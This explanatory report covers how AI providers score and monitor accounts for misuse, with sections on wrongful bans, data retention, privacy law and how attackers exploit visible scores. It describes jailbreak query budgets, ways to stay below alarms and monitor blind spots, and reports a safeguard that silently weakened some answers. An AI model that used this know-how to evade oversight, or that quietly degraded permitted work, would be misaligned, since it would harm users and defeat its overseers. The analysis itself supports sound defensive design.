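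An average false-alarm rate can hide large differences between groups of users. The cyber-misuse probe that Alfano and colleagues built flagged harmless cybersecurity requests about ten times as often as ordinary coding sessions. Suppose that one account in 100 belongs to a security professional, and that these accounts are also wrongly flagged ten times as often as others. Security professionals would then get about 9% of the false flags. If the overall false-alarm rate were 0.1% per check, and the provider ran independent checks every month, it would wrongly flag about one professional in ten within a year, compared with about one in 90 other users. In practice, the checks would probably flag the same people repeatedly, so fewer people would be affected, but much more often.

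Published figures on wrongful bans are not broken down by group. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. In the previous six months, it banned 1.45 million accounts. The campaign No AI Lockout, which opposes such bans, quotes Anthropic's figures for that period as 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, about one for every thirty appeals.

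The true error rate can't be worked out from these figures. The 42,000 reversals are 0.4% of the bans. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. That is almost certainly too high, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal and someone running 10,000 fake accounts is unlikely to. The rise from one in thirty to one in ten could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became more willing to correct them. Many of the bans may also be unrelated to misuse, because Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as one of the grounds for a ban.

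### Approved access and appeals

A provider can keep some honest professionals out of the review queue by approving them in advance. OpenAI does this for cybersecurity work, but each approval covers only a particular person or service, workspace, model and product, and the more specialised models need a separate approval. These restrictions limit the damage if someone steals an account.

Such a scheme helps the people it approves far more than it helps reviewers. In the example above, approving 90% of the security professionals would remove about 825 false flags, but the share of flags that are correct would rise only from 8.3% to 8.9%. The scheme also favours people with an employer to vouch for them over students and independent researchers. Novelists who write about murder can hardly be expected to apply for approval, and people in distress will not apply.

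Approval also requires identity checks, which can themselves wrongly flag groups of people. In October 2026, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported complaints from people who had lost access to Claude after proving their identity with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, the check penalised people for their passport, which does not show where they live or what they asked Claude.

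Anyone can appeal, but only after the harm is done. A freelancer who wins an appeal after two weeks has still lost two weeks' work. An appeal also needs evidence. If the provider has deleted the chats and kept only a score, there are no messages for the user to explain or the reviewer to reconsider.

### What a stored history costs

To score persistence, a provider has to keep a record of earlier requests and link them to a person or account. But many business customers pay for zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their requests or the model's replies. A law firm or hospital may not be able to use the service without one.

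Zero retention and tracking suspicious activity over time are at least partly compatible. OpenAI can limit access even for zero-retention customers when suspicious cyber activity builds up, so it presumably keeps at least a running count. Approved cybersecurity users do not automatically get zero retention, so some defenders may have to choose between fewer blocks and more privacy.

A pressure score tied to a person counts as profiling under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, including their reliability and behaviour. The GDPR allows profiling but requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it. It also restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Banning a business that depends on the service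 might well have such an effect, but slowing an account for an hour probably would not.

Adding a human reviewer does not necessarily solve the problem. European regulators expect the reviewer's involvement to be meaningful, and someone who simply follows the score hundreds of times a day adds little. A provider also can't always avoid the problem by leaving the decision to its business customer. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies on it heavily. A business that suspended users mainly because of an "abuse score" from its AI provider could put the provider in a similar position.

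### For and against suspicion scores

Civil-liberties objections to these scores start with false alarms. If eleven flags in twelve are wrong, most people with high scores are innocent, and they usually cannot see or dispute their scores. People who know that their questions count towards a score may also stop asking about drugs, abuse or illness, including those who most need an answer. Employers, insurers or the police could later take an interest in scores that a company created to slow down jailbreakers.

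However, a provider that keeps no record of each account cannot make the filter stricter for account B alone. It would have to lower the threshold for all users, which in the invented week would block 25 more ordinary requests a day on one subject. A record also lets a reviewer see that a single alarming message was out of character.

Giansante goes further in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, arguing that companies should have enforceable duties to report dangerous users to the authorities. She points out that banks must report transactions linked to money laundering, and that health professionals must report patients who pose a serious threat. She argues that companies will tend to do nothing if they set their own thresholds and face no consequences for errors.

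A legal duty would correct that bias but could create the opposite one. If the law punished only missed cases, a company would be safest reporting everyone its detector flagged, which in the opening example would mean reporting about 10,000 innocent people to the police along with 900 attackers. The comparison with a doctor also overstates what an AI company knows, because a doctor has usually met the patient, while a classifier has only the text. The duty is easier to defend if it covers only cases that trained people have read and judged dangerous. Pressure on a safeguard should not be enough to trigger it.

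### British Columbia's dispute with OpenAI

A company that keeps chats may have to hand them over. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information about its policies and practices, and about its products' exchanges with the attacker. OpenAI did not comply, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The commissioner's office opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce the information in September. In October, the office announced that OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

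The investigation concerns how ChatGPT uses personal information in its replies, and whether that use is appropriate given that the replies might influence what someone does. It is not about whether OpenAI watched the attacker too closely or should have called the police. The outcome may therefore reveal little about pressure scores, but it could affect how much a regulator can learn about the records behind them.

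The same office has also pressed OpenAI to handle data more carefully. In May, it and three other Canadian authorities found that the original development of ChatGPT had broken privacy laws, according to OIPC of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026). OpenAI promised quarterly progress reports and improvements, including on how long it keeps data, according to Di Felice's *Canadian Privacy Regulators' Joint Investigation into ChatGPT Released* (2026). Commissioners can reasonably want both short retention and full answers after a disaster, but a company cannot produce a chat it has deleted. According to OIPC for BC's *Newsroom*, the British Columbia office ordered the City of Richmond in January to remove surveillance cameras from an intersection, so a safety purpose does not guarantee its approval.

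The attacker's chats may soon be public anyway. In early December a California judge ordered their release in the lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). There are obvious reasons to release these chats, but a court can override a provider's privacy policy, so users who confide in a chatbot cannot rely on that policy alone.

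### Keeping less

A provider can measure persistence without keeping everything, though each way of keeping less has a price.

| Design | What the provider keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Scores without text | the time, subject and score of each request | the wording that separates a nurse from an attacker |
| Text for high scores only | the wording of requests that score above, say, 0.40 | tasks that an attacker split into innocent-looking parts |
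| Short retention | everything, but only for a few days | patient attackers, and the start of any attack that comes to light late |
| Fading total | one number and one time per account | the reasons behind the number |
| Service-wide totals | daily counts for each subject, with no accounts | any means of acting against a particular person |

Storing text only for requests that score above 0.40 would be fairly precise for the two example accounts. The provider would keep the text of three of account A's 400 requests and all 43 of account B's.

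Short retention is riskier. In the invented week, a researcher reported the disguise on day 7. A provider that deleted everything after three days would have 90 of the 250 requests that used it, but nothing from the person who developed it. The security centre that Yang and colleagues studied took 53 days on average to investigate an attack after detecting it, so even a 30-day limit would need an exception for open cases.

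A fading total stores the least about each person, and its half-life determines how long that information lasts. If account B's total halves every hour, it drops from 14.5 to below 0.1 in just over seven hours. If it halves every week, almost nothing fades during the hour of the attempt, so the total starts at about 20 and takes nearly eight weeks to drop below 0.1. While the total lasts, it is personal data, and neither the user nor a reviewer can tell what produced it.

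The provider could avoid some of these losses by combining two designs, keeping a running total for every account and saving the text only after an alarm. For account B, the cumulative sum raised its alarm on the ninth request, so the provider would save the last 34 requests but lose the three blocks at the start. Holding every request for an hour before deleting it would fix that, because B's alarm came about 12 minutes in. Account A never sets off the alarm, so none of its text would be kept longer than an hour, although even that might breach some zero-retention contracts. With the detector from the opening example, the provider would still store chats from about 10,000 innocent users, rather than nearly 10 million.

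## What attackers and customers learn if they see the score

A provider that keeps a running total for each account also has to decide who may see it. Many safeguards reveal only a pass or a fail because a visible score would help an attacker improve.

The filter blocked all of account B's first three requests, even though their scores were falling. If the sender had seen the scores, they would have known that each rewording worked better than the last.

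### What a score is worth to an attacker

Researchers first measured this advantage on image classifiers. A score-based attack uses the classifier's probabilities to choose the next change, while a decision-based attack uses only the final label. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, altered pictures slightly until a classifier gave them a wrong label chosen in advance:

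| What the attacker could see | Attacks that succeeded | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for every label | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding the scores multiplied the attacker's work by more than 200, but that protection did not last. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) had already introduced an effective attack that needed only final decisions, and later researchers made such attacks much faster. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr measured median query counts between 328 and 9,731 for several of these attacks in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023). The attacks they tested had an easier task, since any wrong label counted as a success, so better methods explain only part of the drop.

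Language models show a similar pattern. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) tested seven models against three kinds of attack, including jailbreaks. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about 1,000 queries to succeed. Those who also saw the probabilities of the words in the answer needed about 100, and those who saw the model's reasoning needed a few dozen. Attackers who sent paraphrases without learning from the replies needed far more queries.

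The measured counts closely followed a formula:

fewest queries needed ≈ log<sub>2</sub>(1 ÷ ε) ÷ I

Here ε is the chance of failure that the attacker accepts, and I is the number of bits one reply reveals about success. With ε at 1%, an attacker who learns 0.01 bits per query needs about 664 queries, and one who learns 0.1 bits needs about 66. The proof covers only working out a hidden fact, so the formula is a rule of thumb for jailbreaks.

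A pass-or-fail result carries one bit of information only when both outcomes are equally likely, and it usually carries much less. If a filter blocks 999 attempts in 1,000, the average result carries about 0.011 bits, because the attacker could nearly always have guessed it. UK AISI notes that when a filter blocks every version of an attack, the attacker can't tell whether a small change helped. Pass-or-fail results can still be enough for an attacker, as the institute's own attack in February 2026 showed.

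Hiding probabilities also fails to stop some other attacks on language models. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) reports a jailbreak method that used only the models' text replies. It succeeded in 98% of tests on GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 56% for an earlier method that used probabilities. Both language-model studies looked at the probabilities of a model's own words, not at a safeguard's score, so they do not show how much a visible pressure score would help an attacker, though it would very likely help at least a little.

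### What each recipient needs

Honest users have good reason to want a warning and an explanation, but the provider cannot give them these without also giving them to attackers. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a check may slow an answer and that a notice about a check does not by itself mean they broke a rule. It explains how to contest a block but mentions no score. It also advises users whose request is allowed to try again with a narrower scope. A pressure signal that counts rewording after a block would penalise users for following this advice, so a provider that gives such advice should probably ignore the first rewording or two.

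Secrecy also has drawbacks. In June 2026, critics objected to a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that weakened some answers about developing advanced AI models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026), but users could not tell which requests were affected. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes a widespread feeling among AI researchers that they could never trust the model with their work. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong trade-off", WinBuzzer (2026) reports, and said flagged requests would now go visibly to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The visible switch lets honest users know that a different model answered, but it also gives attackers a pass-or-fail result.

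A business needs more detail than its users do because it can lose access because of what they do. If an organisation's GPT-5 requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access. The business has that week to find the customers responsible. OpenAI can also block a single safety identifier, but it cannot currently unblock one, even if the block was a mistake.

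OpenAI provides businesses with alerts about AI agents that may have misread their instructions. According to OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert*, each alert gives one of four broad categories, a "customer-safe description" and the request's ID, but no score. An alert that a safeguard is under pressure could use the same format. The business could then find the request in its own records and judge the text without learning how high it scored.

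Sometimes the business is itself the attacker, as with the resellers Anthropic found using thousands of fraudulent accounts. A dashboard of abuse scores like Microsoft's would let such a business create fake users and compare the scores of different wordings. Google limits this risk in reCAPTCHA, its service for telling human website visitors from bots. Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites* explains that the service has 11 score levels, but site owners see only four until they add a billing account. Adding one triggers a security review. An AI provider could similarly reserve finer scores for businesses it has checked. A payment card alone would be a weak check, since the fraudulent accounts also used payment methods.

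The provider's own safety staff have the most use for the full record, because only they can change the safeguards. Showing it to them reveals nothing to outsiders unless someone steals a login or leaks the data.

The totals that suit regulators and the public do not normally show how any single request scored, but very detailed totals could still reveal something about scores. If a provider published the daily number of near misses on a subject that normally has 25 a day, someone could send 200 disguised requests in a day and estimate from the increase how many scored just under the threshold. Quarterly totals for broad subjects would make this impractical.

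### Leaks through the provider's response

Withholding the number does little good if the provider's actions reveal it. OpenAI may delay an answer to a suspicious user while it runs more checks, as a mild first step. A user who gets a slow answer can then infer that the request probably looked suspicious but not bad enough to stop. Kaneko and Baldwin mention patterns in response times among the signals that speed up attacks.

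Steps that depend on a running total reveal information about scores more slowly. Suppose a provider warns an account when its cumulative sum reaches 1, slows it at 3 and suspends it at 5. With an allowance of 0.20, account B would get the warning on its second request, the slowdown on its ninth and the suspension on its 17th. If the same person tried a new disguise on another account and went from slowdown to suspension in 16 requests instead of eight, they would know that the new disguise scored lower.

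If a provider delays acting on the score, senders have a harder time working out what triggered the action. A provider that acted on totals once a day would give account B's sender a single result for all 43 requests. But the last 34 would go through only the ordinary filter, and an honest user would get a warning hours after the question that prompted it. Delay is therefore better suited to bans than to blocks on dangerous answers.

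Reporting the score in four coarse bands reveals at most 2 bits of information per result, compared with up to 6.6 for a score with 100 possible values. An attacker can still notice when a request crosses from one band to the next. Honest users near an edge are also treated arbitrarily, since an account at 3.01 is slowed while one at 2.99 is not.

Lee and colleagues point out that a defender can easily counter score-based attacks on image classifiers by rounding the visible scores or adding noise to them. Randomising the decision itself is riskier. If a filter picked a new threshold between 0.40 and 0.60 for every request, one that scored 0.55 would pass a quarter of the time, so its sender would need only four tries on average. An honest user might find the same question blocked one day and answered the next. A provider could avoid both problems by randomising only the timing of its account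 reviews.

### Attackers who stay below the alarm

An attacker who knows that flags lead to bans will try to avoid them. In the image attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues examined, the classifier flagged half or more of the queries. They redesigned the attacks and cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though the new versions usually needed more unflagged queries. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, the redesigned attack needed 79 flagged queries instead of 172. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues, however, that even a few hundred bad queries are plenty to alert a defender.

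Avoiding flags can also cost more than it saves. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) supposes that 100 flagged queries might use up 10 accounts, and a million unflagged ones about 400. At those rates, one flagged query costs as much as 250 unflagged ones. The table applies them to an invented attack and two stealthier versions:

| Attack | Flagged queries | Unflagged queries | Accounts used up |
|---|---|---|---|
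| Ordinary | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Half the flags, three times the unflagged queries | 500 | 3,000 | 51 |
| Half the flags, 350 times the unflagged queries | 500 | 350,000 | 190 |

The two stealthier versions roughly match trade-offs that Debenedetti and colleagues measured, though the last row is slightly too favorable to the attacker. Stealth is easy when a provider counts only blocks, but also counting near misses and related queries makes every unflagged attempt riskier for the attacker.

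### Attackers who raise false pressure

Some attackers want the safeguard to block other people. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, added about 30 innocent-looking characters to harmless requests, and the guard model Llama Guard 3 blocked over 97% of them. This attack is harder than sending a few messages, because it requires a copy of the guard model and a way to alter the victim's software, for example through phishing. Attackers without such access can do something similar to grouping defences by sending hostile queries that get popular subjects blocked.

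A pressure signal could make the damage worse. If each blocked request scored 0.50, the victim's cumulative sum would rise by 0.30 each time and reach the alarm level of 3 on the tenth request. The provider might then suspend someone who had only asked ordinary questions. A reviewer who read the requests would have a good chance of noticing the same odd fragment across unrelated subjects, which is another reason to have a person look before the provider takes any harsh step.

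### When a low reading means nothing

A week without alarms can mean that nobody attacked or that the monitor missed an attack. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an attack in any week. If the monitor catches 60% of attacks, a week without alarms lowers the chance that one took place to about 2%. If it catches none, the chance is still 5%, but the dashboard looks the same in both cases.

Some traffic never reaches the monitor. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the company's checks on agents cover one of its developer interfaces but not the older Chat Completions interface. A business that uses only Chat Completions will get no alerts from these checks, whatever its agents do.

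One safeguard can also hide a gap in another. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines how many of the refusals credited to a guardrail actually come from it. A guardrail that does not read images will miss a harmful request inside one, but if the model refuses anyway, the system looks safe. Staff might notice the gap only after a new model refuses less often. Extending the guardrail to images closed the gap on the models tested, but the guardrail then blocked more harmless requests.

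Good average results can be misleading too. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, tested an alarm for programs that use AI to sort text into categories. An attacker can plant a note in the text to change the category, and the alarm goes off when the model's confidence in its answer is low. On news articles, a changed answer had a lower confidence score than a normal one in 92% to 93% of comparisons. Yet when set to a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm missed 36% to 73% of the changes that a plain note caused in large language models. Yao and colleagues recommend testing such alarms at the setting people will use.

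### Planted attacks and random reviews

A provider can test its monitor by sending known attacks from accounts that look ordinary. If the monitor catches 90 of 100, it probably catches between 84% and 96% of similar attacks. The test accounts have to face the usual penalties, unlike those in UK AISI's tests, or the provider will not learn how soon its account monitor would stop a real attacker. The provider also needs to keep a private list of its planted attacks so that it can exclude them from its pressure figures, which they would otherwise inflate.

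The test text should stay private as well. Anthropic published a phrase that made Claude refuse, so that developers could check how their software handled refusals. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* describes how the phrase became a way to stop Claude from working and turned up in malware. Anthropic had disabled it by May 2026.

Planted attacks test only for methods that somebody at the provider has thought of. To find others, reviewers can read a random sample of unflagged conversations, but they can easily miss rare attacks. If one unflagged conversation in 100,000 is part of an attack, reviewers who read 3,000 have about a 3% chance of finding one. If they find none, they can be fairly confident only that the rate is below one in 1,000. On a service with 10 million conversations, that could still mean thousands of attacks.

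Reviewers would find more attackers by sampling more conversations from new accounts, near misses and dangerous subjects, as long as part of the sample stays fully random to catch those who fit none of these descriptions. Even then, nearly all the conversations they read would come from people who had done nothing wrong.
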